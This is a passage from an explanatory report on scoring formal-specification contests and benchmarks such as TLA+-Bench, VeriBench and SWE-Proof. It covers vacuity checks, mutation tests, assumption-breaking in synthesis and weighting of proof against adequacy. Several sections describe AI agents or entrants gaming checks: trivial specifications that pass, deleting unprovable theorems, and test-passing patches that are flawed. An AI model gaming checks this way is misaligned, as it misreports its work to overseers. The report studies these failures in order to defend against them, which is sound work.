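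The opposite danger is that the model guesses what the author meant and describes that instead of what the author wrote. ChatGPT did something similar when it corrected the wrong factorisation without saying so.

Participants in Siu and colleagues' study did no better with English rules than with formulas, which is another reason for caution. They weren't comparing two descriptions, so the study didn't test back-translation directly, but it suggests that the difficulty lies partly in working out what a rule allows, not just in reading unfamiliar symbols. It may therefore be more useful to ask the model for consequences than for a paraphrase. For example, if organisers ask which outputs "ordered" accepts for [3, 1, 3], the model's answer should include [] and [0, 0, 0] as well as [1, 3, 3]. They can then check each output by running the specification.

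### Organising review in a contest

Two reviewers are better than one if they make different mistakes. If each misses 40% of weak specifications and their mistakes are independent, both miss the same one only 16% of the time. They should therefore work separately, without knowing who submitted the entry or what the other reviewer decided. The Rust library contest already requires two committee members to approve each entry. But if both reviewers tend to stop at the first good example, their mistakes won't be independent. In VeriContest, 60 weak postconditions got past expert review.

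To counter this tendency, Siu and colleagues suggest showing people several specifications and asking which one is valid, instead of asking whether a single one is. In a contest, reviewers could see the entrant's specification among altered versions of it, without knowing which is which. The researchers propose this as something to test, so organisers would have to try it first.

A published checklist would tell entrants what reviewers look for and make it harder for reviewers to skip a step. For a contest in which entrants write the specification, the SP1 review and Buzzard's questions suggest something like this:

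- Which inputs does the precondition exclude, and does the task exclude them too?
- Does at least one input meet all the assumptions together?
- What does each definition in the specification mean, including those in other files?
- Does the specification accept the empty output, a constant, or the input unchanged?
- Does the proof depend on any axiom or unfinished step?

The best evidence for using a checklist is that Hicks's agent followed a fixed list of steps and found faults that Gunton thinks a manual review of the assumptions alone would have missed. Writing a good checklist takes practice. Greenman and colleagues revised their written guide for classifying people's mistakes 18 times over eight rounds. Two of them then applied it separately to 28 formulas and reached an agreement score of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This shows that people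 can apply written criteria consistently, though two reviewers who agree can still both be wrong.

Entrants need a way to appeal because the organisers may have made the mistake, as happened with many of CLEVER's references. An appeal is easiest to settle when the entrant supplies a specific input and output that show the verdict is wrong. If the disagreement is about an ambiguous description, someone who didn't make the first decision should judge whether the entrant's reading was reasonable.

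At 15 minutes per review, as for CLEVER's references, having two reviewers per entry would take 500 hours in total for 1,000 entries but only 10 hours for 20 finalists. If organisers review only the finalists, however, trivial entries can displace honest ones from the final. Whenever reviewers reject a finalist, they should therefore review the next entry in the ranking, until they have filled every place.

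## How can a specification be scored when it should leave freedom?

A specification of sorting integers should accept one output for each input. Many other tasks have several right answers, and an adequate specification has to accept all of them, so a contest that rewards single-output specifications would penalise adequate ones. Organisers can instead check which differences between outputs matter, whether each part of the specification can affect the result, and whether the program passes only because the assumptions don't hold. These checks expose many empty specifications, but they can't show how much freedom the task was meant to allow. Nobody has written down how much freedom the most ambitious AI safety proposals are meant to allow.

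### Sorting people by age

Suppose the task is to sort people by age, and the input is Ana (30), Ben (25), Cem (30). Ben comes first, but Ana and Cem can follow in either order. The postcondition "the output is a rearrangement of the input with ages in ascending order" correctly accepts both outputs. The number of right answers grows quickly with ties. If five people share one age and five share another, there are 5! × 5! = 14,400.

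The DafnyCert harness has Dafny try to prove that any two accepted outputs are equal, which is false here. Mutation testing makes the specification look even worse. One mutant of the insertion program puts each new item in front of the first larger or equal one. This made no difference for integers, but for people the original returns Ben, Ana, Cem and the mutant returns Ben, Cem, Ana. Both outputs meet the specification, so the mutant and this input form a valid certificate of weakness, but deducting points for it would be a mistake because nothing is wrong with the specification.

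An entrant could avoid the deduction by adding "people of the same age keep their original order". The specification then allows only one output, but is too strong because it rejects correct programs that break ties differently.

Organisers could adapt the harness by stating which differences don't matter. Write y₁ ~ y₂ for "these two answers are interchangeable". In this task, that means that they contain the same people and have the same ages in the same positions. The specification should then meet two conditions:

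- If P(x), Q(x, y₁) and Q(x, y₂) hold, then y₁ ~ y₂.
- If P(x) and Q(x, y₁) hold and y₁ ~ y₂, then Q(x, y₂) holds.

"Ages in order" fails the first condition, because it accepts the empty list as well as Ben, Ana, Cem. The version that preserves the original order fails the second. The adequate specification meets both, but so does "oldest first, and a rearrangement of the input", because the relation doesn't determine which outputs are right. Organisers therefore also need one right output for each input they test. A specification that meets both conditions and accepts that output must accept all the other right outputs and reject everything else.

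This works when the right answers resemble each other in some simple way. A scheduler that assigns jobs to machines may have millions of safe schedules with nothing in common except that they are safe. To say which are interchangeable, the organisers would have to define "safe", and that definition is already most of a reference specification. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* describes a trade-off between how abstract a specification is and how much detail it gives. It places on one side some earlier analyses in which a specification is expected to determine the exact behaviour of a system's signals.

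Safety properties leave the most freedom. "Two jobs never use the same machine at once" rules out one kind of harm and, by design, leaves everything else open, so a scheduler that never runs a job satisfies it. Organisers can exclude that scheduler by adding a liveness property, which requires something to happen eventually, such as "every job that arrives eventually runs". Liveness properties can also be satisfied trivially.

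### Promises that nothing ever tests

Suppose the sorting program is a service that runs continuously, and its specification is "whenever a list arrives, the service eventually returns it in order". A service that can never receive a list satisfies this. In temporal logic, the property is

G(r → F a),

where G means "at every moment", F means "now or at some later moment", r means "a list arrives" and a means "the service returns it in order". If r is never true, the implication always holds. A model checker, which examines every state a system can reach, will report success.

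Researchers in model checking call this vacuity. As Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, recount, Beer and colleagues proposed an efficient way to detect it for a restricted set of properties, and Kupferman and Vardi extended the approach to more expressive ones. The basic idea is to replace part of the formula and see whether the result can change:

| Part replaced | Replacement | New property | What it means if the system passes |
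|---|---|---|---|
| F a | false | No list ever arrives | Nothing ever tests the promise |
| r | true | The service keeps returning ordered lists forever | The arrival of a list makes no difference to the result |

Each part needs only one replacement. Replacing F a with "false" makes the property as hard to satisfy as possible, so a system that still passes would pass with any other replacement. For r, which is on the other side of the arrow, the hardest replacement is "true". Organisers can therefore run both tests with an ordinary model checker. A part that occurs on both sides of the arrow may have no single hardest replacement, and then the test is more complicated.

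A system that fails the harder property provides useful evidence. Kupferman and Vardi point out in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* that model checkers produce a counterexample when a property fails, but most produce no comparable evidence when it holds. If the service fails "no list ever arrives", the counterexample is a run in which a list does arrive. Because the original property holds, the service must eventually return that list in order, and a reviewer can read the run to see it do so.

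Vacuity doesn't always mean that something is wrong. Purandare and Somenzi describe vacuous properties as ones that can be strengthened without failing, and write that they *often* point to a problem in the system, its environment or the property. But a scheduler that gives every job a turn each minute satisfies "every job that asks gets a turn" vacuously, because asking makes no difference, and nothing is wrong with the scheduler. Organisers have good reason to reject an entry if no list can ever arrive, but if lists can arrive and merely make no difference, organisers should look into why.

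Both tests need a system to run on, and entrants who submit only a specification don't provide one. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* notes that it isn't obvious how even to define vacuity without a system.

### The 30 correct answers in TLA+-Bench

*TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) tested how often AI-written specifications pass a model checker without establishing much. TLA+ is a language for describing systems with many interacting parts. A language model turns a plain-language description of a system into a TLA+ module, which defines the system's starting states, possible steps and properties. The organisers supply a configuration file that names the properties to check, and the model checker TLC checks them in every reachable state.

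The configuration file contains only the names of the properties. The entrant's module defines them, so a trivial definition can pass, as it can with comparator.

The researchers started with 146 tasks and removed 46 whose reference system has only one reachable state. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the remaining 100 once. Of the 300 modules, 30 passed. Most failures came from names that didn't match the configuration file, which the models couldn't see.

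Bisharat and colleagues then applied a "substantive" screen to the 30 passes, which counts a pass only if the system reaches more than one state and TLC checks a property of its behaviour. Twelve qualified. Nine others never left their initial state, like a sorting service that starts with no list and stays that way. In the remaining nine, TLC checked only a type invariant, for instance that a variable always holds a whole number. Some of those nine may have failed the screen because of the organisers' configuration files, which determine the properties TLC checks. Of the dataset's 403 configuration files, 112 name no property.

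The other test replaces every checked invariant (a property that must hold in every state) with "true" and runs TLC again. A pass "survives" if the new run fails, which the researchers take as evidence that the invariant constrained something. Of the 30 passes, 12 had only temporal properties, which the test can't handle, and the researchers counted those passes as not surviving. Five of the other 18 survived.

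| What counts as correct | Share of 300 modules |
|---|---|
| Any pass, when the models also receive the required names (new attempts) | 18.7% |
| Any pass | 10.0% |
| Substantive passes | 4.0% |
| Passes that survive the replacement test | 1.7% |

Bisharat and colleagues attribute the difference between 12 and 5 to the replacement test being stricter, since the property itself must affect the result. That explanation is doubtful because Beer's method replaces part of a property with something harder to satisfy, whereas "true" is the easiest property to satisfy. A system that passed with the real invariant should also pass with "true", unless the module also uses the invariant's definition to determine what the system does.

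One of the benchmark's tasks, a 12-hour clock, shows how that can happen. The same definition (the hour is between 1 and 12) serves as both the starting condition and the invariant. Replacing it with "true" removes the starting condition, so TLC has no initial hour and the run fails. The clock therefore passes the test, but only because its module uses one definition twice. If a sorting module defined "the output is ordered" separately and used it only as an invariant, the rerun would succeed and the test would mark a good property as vacuous.

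The 4.0% is therefore the more informative figure. The 1.7% shouldn't count as an estimate of how many modules establish something, and the researchers call it a conservative lower bound. They suggest changing the reference in future and requiring the checker to notice the change, which would be a better test. The three models are well behind those available in October 2026, so none of these rates is a good guide to current systems.

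### Winning by breaking the assumptions

A specification for a continuous system usually includes assumptions about its environment, such as how often users send requests. The system then has to meet its guarantees only if the assumptions hold, so it can satisfy the specification by making them fail. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a football coach who promises to win if no player gets injured, and then injures a player.

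One of their examples carries over to the sorting service. Suppose the specification assumes that the client keeps sending lists forever, but never sends a new one before getting the last one back. It guarantees that the service returns every list, sorted, at the next step. If the service never returns anything, then after the first list the client must either send another too early or stop sending. Either way, one of the assumptions fails, so the service has met its specification.

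This can happen without anyone intending it. Bloem and colleagues study synthesis, in which a tool builds a program directly from a specification, and the tool may find this solution first. Many tools work with a restricted class of specifications called GR(1), for which synthesis is relatively fast. These tools apply a stricter rule, under which the system must keep its step-by-step guarantees for as long as the environment keeps its step-by-step assumptions. This catches the service above, which breaks its guarantee before the client has violated any assumption. But if the guarantee is only that the service *eventually* returns each list, no single step violates it, so the stricter rule does not prevent the trick.

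In *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, Maoz and Ringert examined 79 specifications and found that this weakness is common. Their tools also identify a minimal set of assumptions responsible for it. The test is similar to vacuity detection. According to *Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026), a tool runs the test by dropping the system's other obligations, replacing its goal with "false", and checking whether the system can still win. No system can achieve "false", so a system that wins must be making the assumptions fail.

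Conner and colleagues build controllers for robots, whose actions can fail and need retrying. One way they wrote the assumption about retries sometimes produced controllers that met the specification but entered loops from which the robot could never reach its goal. They therefore also inspect each finished controller for such loops, and their software does not install any controller that has them. A contest should test the specification and inspect each entry, because testing the specification shows only that a system *could* cheat in this way, not whether a particular entry does.

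### Fixing, pricing and testing assumptions

The simplest defence is for organisers to write the assumptions and forbid entrants to add any, but the organisers can still choose badly. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) gives an example with requests, grants and cancellations, in which no system can succeed because the environment can cancel all the time. Assuming that nobody ever cancels makes the task possible, but then a system that ignores cancellations counts as correct.

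Organisers can also check that the environment can meet the assumptions *whatever* the system does. Bloem and colleagues explain that a synthesis tool can do this by swapping the two sides' roles. The client of the sorting service fails the check, since it can't both keep sending lists and wait for each reply unless the service cooperates. However, Bloem and colleagues consider this condition rather strong, and a contest that insisted on it would lose some reasonable tasks. Organisers could instead judge the entry rather than the assumptions. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019) and Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert's *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* both give ways to build systems that don't prevent the environment from meeting its assumptions. A contest could require a proof that each entry has this property, much as zk.golf requires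 completeness.

If entrants may choose their own assumptions, organisers could give more points for weaker ones. Logic alone can't rank them all. For example, neither "no list has more than 1,000 items" nor "at most one list arrives per second" implies the other. *A Weakness Measure for GR(1) Formulae*, by Cavezza, Alrajeh and György, proposes a numerical measure that could help. But an assumption can exclude very little and still exclude the cases that matter. "No list has exactly 1,000 items" would probably lose few points under any measure of this kind, and so would the assumption that hid the JALR bug in SP1.

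That leaves testing. Organisers can compare the assumptions with records of real use, or break them on purpose and watch what the system does. Bloem and colleagues imagine a flight control system designed for fewer than 100 planes arriving at once. When one too many arrives, the specification no longer requires anything, so the system may stop serving every plane. They suggest valuing outcomes differently:

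| Outcome | Ordinary correctness | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions hold, guarantees fail | 0 | 0 |
| Assumptions fail, guarantees fail | 1 | 1 |
| Assumptions fail, guarantees hold | 1 | 2 |
| Assumptions hold, guarantees hold | 1 | 2 |

The numbers show only an order of preference. With the alternative values, a system gains by continuing to land planes after the assumption fails. But a system that breaks the assumption on purpose still gets 1, so a contest would also need a rule against that.

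### Proofs about AI systems

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes using proofs of this kind to make advanced AI safe. In its approach, a *world model* describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world, and a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then either proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

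The world model contains the assumptions, so an error in it can undermine the whole guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, and the proof covers those n steps, the system will meet the specification with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

An error rate of one in 100,000 leaves 99% after 1,000 steps, but one in 1,000 leaves only 37%. The formula doesn't include mistakes in the safety specification, and improving the world model wouldn't fix them.

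Several checks from program contests still apply. Organisers can confirm that the world model permits at least one situation and that the proof uses only approved axioms. They can also replace the AI system with one designed to cause harm and run the verifier again. If the verifier accepts that system too, then either harm is impossible in the world model or the specification doesn't forbid it, so the original proof is little evidence that the original system is safe. An AI system that does nothing will satisfy many safety specifications, so organisers have to measure usefulness separately.

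Hidden reference specifications and held-out examples only work if somebody knows the right answer, as is the case in some of the applications that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. If an AI system translates a program from C to Rust, the C program is the reference, and if it screens orders for synthetic DNA, known pathogens are examples to reject. But if a chatbot must never give harmful advice, whether its advice is harmful may depend on countless facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about the borderline cases. A contest could collect examples of obviously harmful advice, but they would reveal little about how a specification behaves in the cases where it is most likely to be wrong.

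### Where would the safety specifications come from?

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want humans to keep control of writing specifications, with AI helping to make sure that nothing is missing. They recommend starting with properties that are easy to state, such as that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. A computer that admits nobody satisfies this specification, and so does one that admits a thief with a stolen password. The example is still a good place to start, because people can spot such gaps quickly.

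Dalrymple and colleagues expect specifications to get harder to write as AI systems take on more open-ended work, and discuss several ways to obtain them:

- People can write a measurable substitute for a vague idea such as harm. The substitute may stop tracking the idea once a system optimises for it, which is just what a contest encourages entrants to do.
- A system can learn a specification from data about human preferences. Most kinds of data fit several different specifications, even in unlimited amounts, and the result is hard for people to read.
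- People can require more than safety needs, for example that a system has no incentive to influence the outside world. This rules out a lot of useful behaviour as well.
- People can specify the whole system instead of its parts. Defining safe driving may be feasible even if nobody can define correct recognition of a pedestrian.

They also suggest using AI to criticise proposed specifications and to find cases where two candidates disagree. Finding disagreements looks the most promising for a contest, because a person only has to judge one concrete case instead of a page of logic, but it fails when both candidates have the same gap.

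The challenge problems at the end of *Provably safe systems* could be developed into contests, and one of them avoids much of the difficulty because the organisers know the right answer. They choose a known algorithm, use it to generate data, and train a neural network on that data. Entrants receive the network and have to recover the algorithm "or an equivalent one". Tegmark and Omohundro's example is Quicksort, a standard sorting method. The organisers would still have to decide what "equivalent" means. If the network sorts a few lists wrongly, a verified sorting program recovers the algorithm but doesn't describe what the network actually does, and anyone who wants to know whether the network is safe needs that description.

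## How should specification checks enter the score?

If organisers add points for a good specification to points for a proof, an entrant can still collect the proof points with a specification that requires nothing. To prevent this, organisers should multiply the two marks or award proof points only when the specification reaches a pass mark. Neither rule helps if a trivial specification can get a good mark, so organisers also need a sound way to measure adequacy.

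### Adding, multiplying or setting a pass mark

Suppose each entry in the sorting task gets two marks between 0 and 1. The proof mark is the share of the specification that the entrant has proved. The adequacy mark measures how well the specification separates right behaviour from wrong. The table compares three entries. The vacuous one covers only lists that are both longer than 10 items and shorter than 5, so it covers none. The honest one describes sorting almost correctly, but the entrant has proved only half of it. The last one returns zeros and specifies "ordered, same length". The organisers test this specification on four wrong outputs for [3, 1, 3]. It rejects [], [1, 3] and [3, 3, 1] but accepts [0, 0, 0].

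| Entry | Proof | Adequacy | 70 points for proof plus 30 for adequacy | Proof × adequacy | Proof mark, if adequacy is at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuous | 1 | 0 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, half proved | 0.5 | 0.9 | 62 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Returns zeros | 1 | 0.75 | 92.5 | 0.75 | 0 |

With the sum, the vacuous entry beats the honest one. Changing the weights doesn't really help, because the vacuous entry always gets the full weight of the proof. If the proof counts for less than 64% of the total, the honest entry wins this comparison, but an honest entry that proved less would still lose.

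The product gives the vacuous entry zero, as the Cyber Grand Challenge's formula did for a program that did nothing. But the entry that returns zeros now wins, because its specification has only one gap, and that gap lets its wrong program pass. The pass mark excludes that entry here, but only because the organisers chose so few wrong outputs. If they had used 50, and only five were ordered lists of the right length, its adequacy would be 0.9. Whatever formula they use, organisers therefore also need to run the program on held-out inputs and reject the entry if any answer is wrong.

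A pass mark is also harsh on borderline entries. If a specification handles 80% of all possible examples correctly and the organisers test it on 50, it reaches a pass mark of 0.8 only slightly more than half the time. Getting one more example wrong can lose the entrant the whole score, whereas it changes the product by a few per cent.

Scoring adequacy as the share of correct verdicts can be too generous. An average task in the Codeforces benchmark described earlier has 158 examples that a specification should accept and 76 that it should reject, so a specification that accepts everything would score 0.68. It's safer to compute the share separately for valid inputs, invalid inputs, right outputs and wrong outputs, and to use the lowest of the four. A specification that accepts everything then scores 0, and so does one whose precondition excludes every input.

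### VeriBench's combined score

CLEVER has the strictest pass mark because Thakur and colleagues require both proofs. This stops trivial entries, but when nearly every system scores zero, as happened in 2025, the results can't show which system came closest.

*VeriBench* multiplies instead. Its score for a translation from Python to Lean has five factors, each between 0 and 1:

- whether Lean accepts the file at all (0 or 1);
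- the share of the agent's own theorems that it has proved;
- a language model's estimate of how well those theorems match the reference theorems;
- whether the reference program passes the reference tests (0 or 1);
- the share of the reference theorems that have complete proofs.

The score is the geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the product:

(f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × f₄ × f₅)^(1/5).

The researchers rejected an ordinary average because a high mark for a file that compiles could make up for theorems that hardly match the reference. In formal verification, one broken stage can invalidate the whole result. The factors also limit each other. An agent can raise the second factor by deleting theorems it can't prove, but this should lower the third.

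The last two factors measure the organisers' work, so the researchers rank agents by the cube root of the product of the first three. Codex's marks on those three were 1.000, 0.237 and 0.102, which give 0.289. Including all five factors would raise its score to 0.417 without any change in the agent's work. An ordinary average of the first three would give 0.446. The choice between the cube root and the ordinary average matters most for Claude Code, which scored 0.224, barely ahead of a single call to the same model without tools (0.209). With an ordinary average it would have led by 0.404 to 0.232, mainly because all its files compiled.

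Taking the cube root of the product weakens the protection against trivial entries. Suppose the judge gives a trivial theorem 1 out of 10, and an entrant submits one, fully proved, for each of 100 tasks. Each scores the cube root of 0.1, or about 0.46. Another entrant solves 40 tasks perfectly, submits nothing for the rest, and loses with an average of 0.40. Without the root, the first entrant would average 0.10 and the second would win with 0.40. The root doesn't change the ranking on a single task, but it can change the ranking when organisers average over many.

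The order of calculation also matters. VeriBench's main table averages each factor over all tasks and then multiplies the averages. Suppose an agent proves an empty theorem on one task, and on another states the right theorem without proving it. Each task scores 0, but the average factors are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and their geometric mean is 0.63. VeriBench also publishes the results calculated in the other order, and notes that the two differ. A contest should multiply within each task before averaging across tasks.

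Organisers also have to ensure that submissions that should score 0 under the scoring formula actually do. The example on *VeriBench*'s project page shows a score of 0.26 for a file whose only theorem is unproved, though it should score 0 under the published formula. The number is probably just illustrative.

### SWE-Proof's layers of checks

Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) seem to describe the most complete set of checks, in *SWE-PROOF*. They started from SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks in which an AI agent must fix a reported problem in a real Python project and hidden tests judge the result. Agents that could see the known fix wrote a formal specification for each task, and a specification entered the benchmark only after passing every check. The checks were built for organisers' specifications, but most would also work on an entrant's.

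Some of the checks are purely mechanical:

- The known correct program must verify.
- The old program, with the reported bug, must fail. If the fix repairs several faults, there is an old version for each.
- Mutants of the correct program must fail.
- The file must contain no unproved steps and none of the constructs that make a specification vacuous.
- The known fix must pass the project's own hidden tests.

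Checking whether the old, buggy program verifies against a specification takes little effort and catches many inadequate specifications. Suppose the bug report is "sorting drops repeated values". The old program's output is always ordered, so the program would verify against a specification that only requires ordered output, and the organisers would know that this specification is too weak. The check would also catch a precondition that excludes lists with repeated values, because the old program would verify in that case too. If a contest has no known bug, the organisers could plant one.

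Language models make the other checks by attacking the specification without seeing the known fix. One has to write a program that verifies even though a reader of the report would call it wrong. Others look for correct behaviour that the specification rejects, or for a case in which the specification and the report disagree. Where an attack produces a program, the verifier decides whether it succeeds, and the researchers don't treat an attacker's opinion as a verdict. When an attack succeeds, the specification goes back for revision and the program becomes a permanent test. The project now has 23,482 such test programs, including those for a second benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. About two thirds are wrong programs that the verifier must reject, and the rest are correct programs that it must accept.

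Specifications must also pass a leakage gate, because agents will later see some of them. A program searches the specification for names and file paths from the fix, and a language model tries to reconstruct the fix from the specification. If the program finds a match or the model reconstructs the fix, the researchers normally reject the task.

According to Ma and colleagues, no check can guarantee that a specification matches what people meant by an informal description. They treat the report, the human-written tests and the known fix together as evidence of the intended meaning. If all three share a mistake, a specification with the same mistake could pass every gate.

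### Why the mutation gate stops at 80%

Across both benchmarks, the researchers made 25,457 mutants. The verifiers rejected 25,163 and accepted 211, for a mutation score of 99.17%. The other 83 apparently produced no verdict. For 1,996 of the 2,133 specifications the researchers could test this way, the verifier rejected every mutant.

They require only 80% for each specification, because a surviving mutant may have changed something that the specification leaves open on purpose, such as the order of two people of the same age. Demanding 100% would exclude some adequate specifications and encourage authors to describe one particular program.

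The score also depends on the verifier. Of the 211 survivors, 177 came from Nagini, the Python verifier. Ma and colleagues attribute this to Nagini's specifications, which describe changes to stored data and leave more of the program unconstrained. A contest that lets entrants choose their verifier shouldn't apply the same mutation threshold to every verifier.

### What happens when the agent writes the specification

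Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85.0% of the 500 tasks when judged by hidden tests alone. Its pass rate fell to 58.2% after auditors searched for tests that its patches failed and the known fixes passed. Ma and colleagues say that about a quarter of the test-passing patches were flawed, but the 26.8-point drop is a share of all tasks. It amounts to 31.5% of the patches that passed the hidden tests. The audit result needs confirmation because, according to an appendix, the researchers hadn't run this audit. In a related run whose results they describe in detail, the audit confirmed faults in 122 of 421 test-passing patches (29.0%).

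Giving the agent a correct formal specification raised the resolution rate to 95.1%, averaged over three verifiers. Some of that gain came from learning which functions to change. With only that information, the agent resolved 88.2% of tasks in the main results and an average of 92.3% in four repeated runs. The specification itself therefore probably added between four and seven points. It added nothing on the larger tasks of SWE-bench Pro.

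When the agent had to write its own specification before fixing the problem, the rate was 83.8% to 85.6%, depending on the verifier, which was no real gain over 85.0%. In a separate experiment, the agent wrote only a specification and a program to go with it, and 56% of the specifications passed an audit by three language models. The most common fault, in 42.5% of cases, was that the specification left out part of the behaviour the report asked for. For example, if a report concerned both sorting a list and merging two sorted lists, a specification might describe sorting correctly but omit merging.

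Proof and a vacuity check revealed almost none of these faults. In four repeated runs with Nagini, the agent's program verified against its own specification in at least 499 of 500 cases each time, and none of the specifications was vacuous, but the audit rejected about half of them.

The audit's results seem to be related to whether a patch works, even though the auditors never saw the patches. Among specifications written alongside patches, 92% of those from failed attempts didn't pass the audit, compared with 51% of those from successful ones. But because of that 51%, a contest meant to produce working programs would lose many of them if it required entrants to supply an adequate specification. It would do better to check the program against the organisers' specification, and to grade the entrant's specification only if writing one is part of the task.

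### Which mistake costs more?

Suppose accepting an inadequate entry does *a* times as much harm as rejecting an adequate one. Organisers should then accept an entry only if they think it is adequate with a probability above

a / (1 + a).

If accepting a bad entry is as bad as rejecting a good one, the threshold is 50%. If it is four times as bad, the threshold is 80%. SV-COMP's scoring of "holds" answers corresponds to a threshold of 94%.

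Appeals are a reason to make specification checks strict, because entrants will contest the rejection of a good specification and can explain why it is right, but they won't report that a trivial one passed. Strictness matters even more when the score is used as a training reward, because a model will repeat any trick the checks miss.

Several strict checks in a row can reject many adequate entries. If six checks each wrongly reject 5% of adequate entries, and their mistakes are independent, together they reject 26%. Organisers can avoid most of these errors by rejecting an entry automatically only when a check produces definite evidence, such as a wrong output that the specification accepts. A low mutation score or a possible problem flagged by a language model should lead to a closer look.

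### Running the cheap checks first

If an entry has to pass every check, the order of the checks doesn't affect which entries pass, but it does affect how long checking takes. When the checks are independent, the fastest order on average is found by dividing each check's time by the share of entries it rejects and starting with the lowest result. For example, a one-minute check that rejects 10% of entries should come before a 15-minute review that rejects half. The average time is then 1 + 0.9 × 15 = 14.5 minutes per entry, compared with 15.5 in the reverse order.

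For a contest in which entrants write specifications, a sensible order would be:

1. Verify the proof, and look for unproved assumptions and changes to the organisers' files.
2. Find an input that meets the precondition, and run the program on held-out inputs.
3. Ask the verifier whether a program that returns 0 or an empty list also meets the specification.
4. Test the specification on held-out examples, and then on mutants.
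5. Have language models look for wrong programs that verify.
6. Have people review the entries that could still win.

Ma and colleagues also put mechanical checks first. Except where an agent submits only a specification, their language models review only submissions that have passed those checks, and can lower a result but never raise it. Even the mechanical checks differ a lot in computing time. A single verification of all their released specifications took 8.4 hours, while running all the test programs took 87 hours.

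Checking whether agents changed a supplied specification takes some care, because comparing the text directly can disqualify almost every submission. When agents had to return the specification along with their program, at most one of the 500 submissions in each run matched the original character for character. But the agents had mostly changed layout, comments and names, and had kept at least 99.9% of the clauses.

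### What to disclose, and when

Before they start, entrants should know the scoring formula, the kinds of check and how undecided results are treated. Otherwise an honest entrant may spend the contest finishing a proof when a better specification would have earned more points.

While the contest is running, organisers can safely return any result that entrants could have computed themselves. In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, the verifier received only the file the agent had written, so its answer couldn't reveal anything about the hidden tests or the known fix. Organisers should withhold the results of hidden checks until the contest closes, since those results can reveal the reference. They can then publish the examples and the attacks so anyone can repeat the scoring.

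Some task descriptions leave out information needed to write a correct specification. One task in SWE-Proof concerns a function in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, that returns a list of thresholds. The description suggests limiting the thresholds to at most 1, but the real fix puts infinity at the start of the list, and the hidden test requires it. No entrant could infer this from the description, and any correct specification must reveal it. The researchers kept such tasks, which numbered between 11 and 37 of the 500 depending on the verifier, and relaxed the leakage gate for them. If entrants write the specification, it would be fairer to repair the description before the contest or leave the task out.

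### How many attempts should count?

Repeated attempts can raise a score even if the entrant learns nothing from them. When Opus 4.8 wrote specifications for the same 500 tasks in four separate runs, about half passed the audit in each run. It passed at least once on 72.2% of the tasks, but all four times on only 23.6%. Counting the best of four attempts would therefore raise its score from about 50% to 72%.

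Some of that variation may come from the audit, because its three judges disagreed about 18% of the specifications. If so, making more attempts also raises the chance that a lenient panel will pass a bad specification.

Organisers should limit submissions to the hidden checks, but they don't need to limit how often entrants run the verifier. The simplest rule is that entrants choose one final submission before they see any hidden results. If organisers want to allow more, they can test each new submission on fresh examples, or lower an entrant's score for failed submissions, as AIxCC did with its accuracy penalty. They should also state the number of attempts beside the score.

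### When the organisers' specification is wrong

Organisers should expect to correct their own specifications, even after careful checks. Since running their experiments, Ma and colleagues have changed at least one clause in 447 of the 500 specifications they gave the agent. They still compare each submission with the version the agent received. They also record which version of the checking code produced each result. They recomputed 102 results when a check became stricter.

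In a live contest, organisers should tell all entrants about a fault at the same time, correct the specification and rerun every stored submission. What happens next depends on the fault:

- If the specification was too weak, entries that pass the corrected version keep their points. The others should get extra time, because their authors answered the question as it stood.
- If it was too strong or infeasible, rerunning may rescue some rejected entries, but it can't help people who gave up on the task. Everyone needs extra time.
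- If there isn't enough time left, the fairest choice is usually to drop the task for everybody.

These rules are a proposal, and a contest may have to adapt them. They can't make up for the hours entrants spend on an impossible task, so organisers should still prove before the contest starts that some program meets each specification. Organisers could also reward whoever reports a fault, as Paradigm does.

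### Letting rivals attack a specification

Organisers could also let entrants check each other's specifications. After the deadline, they would publish the specifications, and entrants would score by submitting a wrong program that satisfies a rival's specification. For example, if a sorting specification requires only that the output be ordered and the same length as the input, a rival could submit a program that returns all zeros. The rival would include a proof that the program satisfies the specification and an input, such as [3, 1, 3], on which its output is wrong. The verifier would check the proof, and the organisers would run the program on that input.

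The rival needs only a single permitted input x and a wrong output y that the specification accepts, not a whole program. From these, the organisers can build a program that returns y for x and matches the entrant's program on every other input. If the entrant's program meets the specification, so does this one. The organisers therefore only need to check that P(x) and Q(x, y) hold, which is usually much easier than verifying a new program. A whole program that returns a constant is still more informative, because it shows that the specification is almost worthless and not just wrong in one place.

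Rivals should be able to report the other faults by submitting an input that the precondition wrongly excludes or a correct answer that the postcondition rejects.

There seems to be no published contest in which rivals score by attacking each other's specifications, so nobody knows how many faults they would find or how many disputes they would cause. Hacks on Codeforces are a good precedent, although they target programs. SWE-Proof is closer because its language-model attackers use wrong programs to attack specifications, though they don't compete for points. Ma and colleagues say that most of their wrong test programs come from attacks that once worked.

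The main advantage of using rivals rather than held-out examples is that a rival can read the specification and notice a deliberate exception, such as the one for lists of exactly 1,000 items. Entrants might respond by writing specifications that are hard to read, so organisers may need to limit their length.

The competition still needs a way to decide whether y is wrong. For sorting, a trusted program can check. For a task with many right answers or an ambiguous description, rivals have an incentive to call every unusual output a fault. A penalty for failed attacks would discourage this. If a successful attack earned 10 points and a failed one lost 5, rivals would expect to gain points from an attack only if they thought its chance of success was above one-third.

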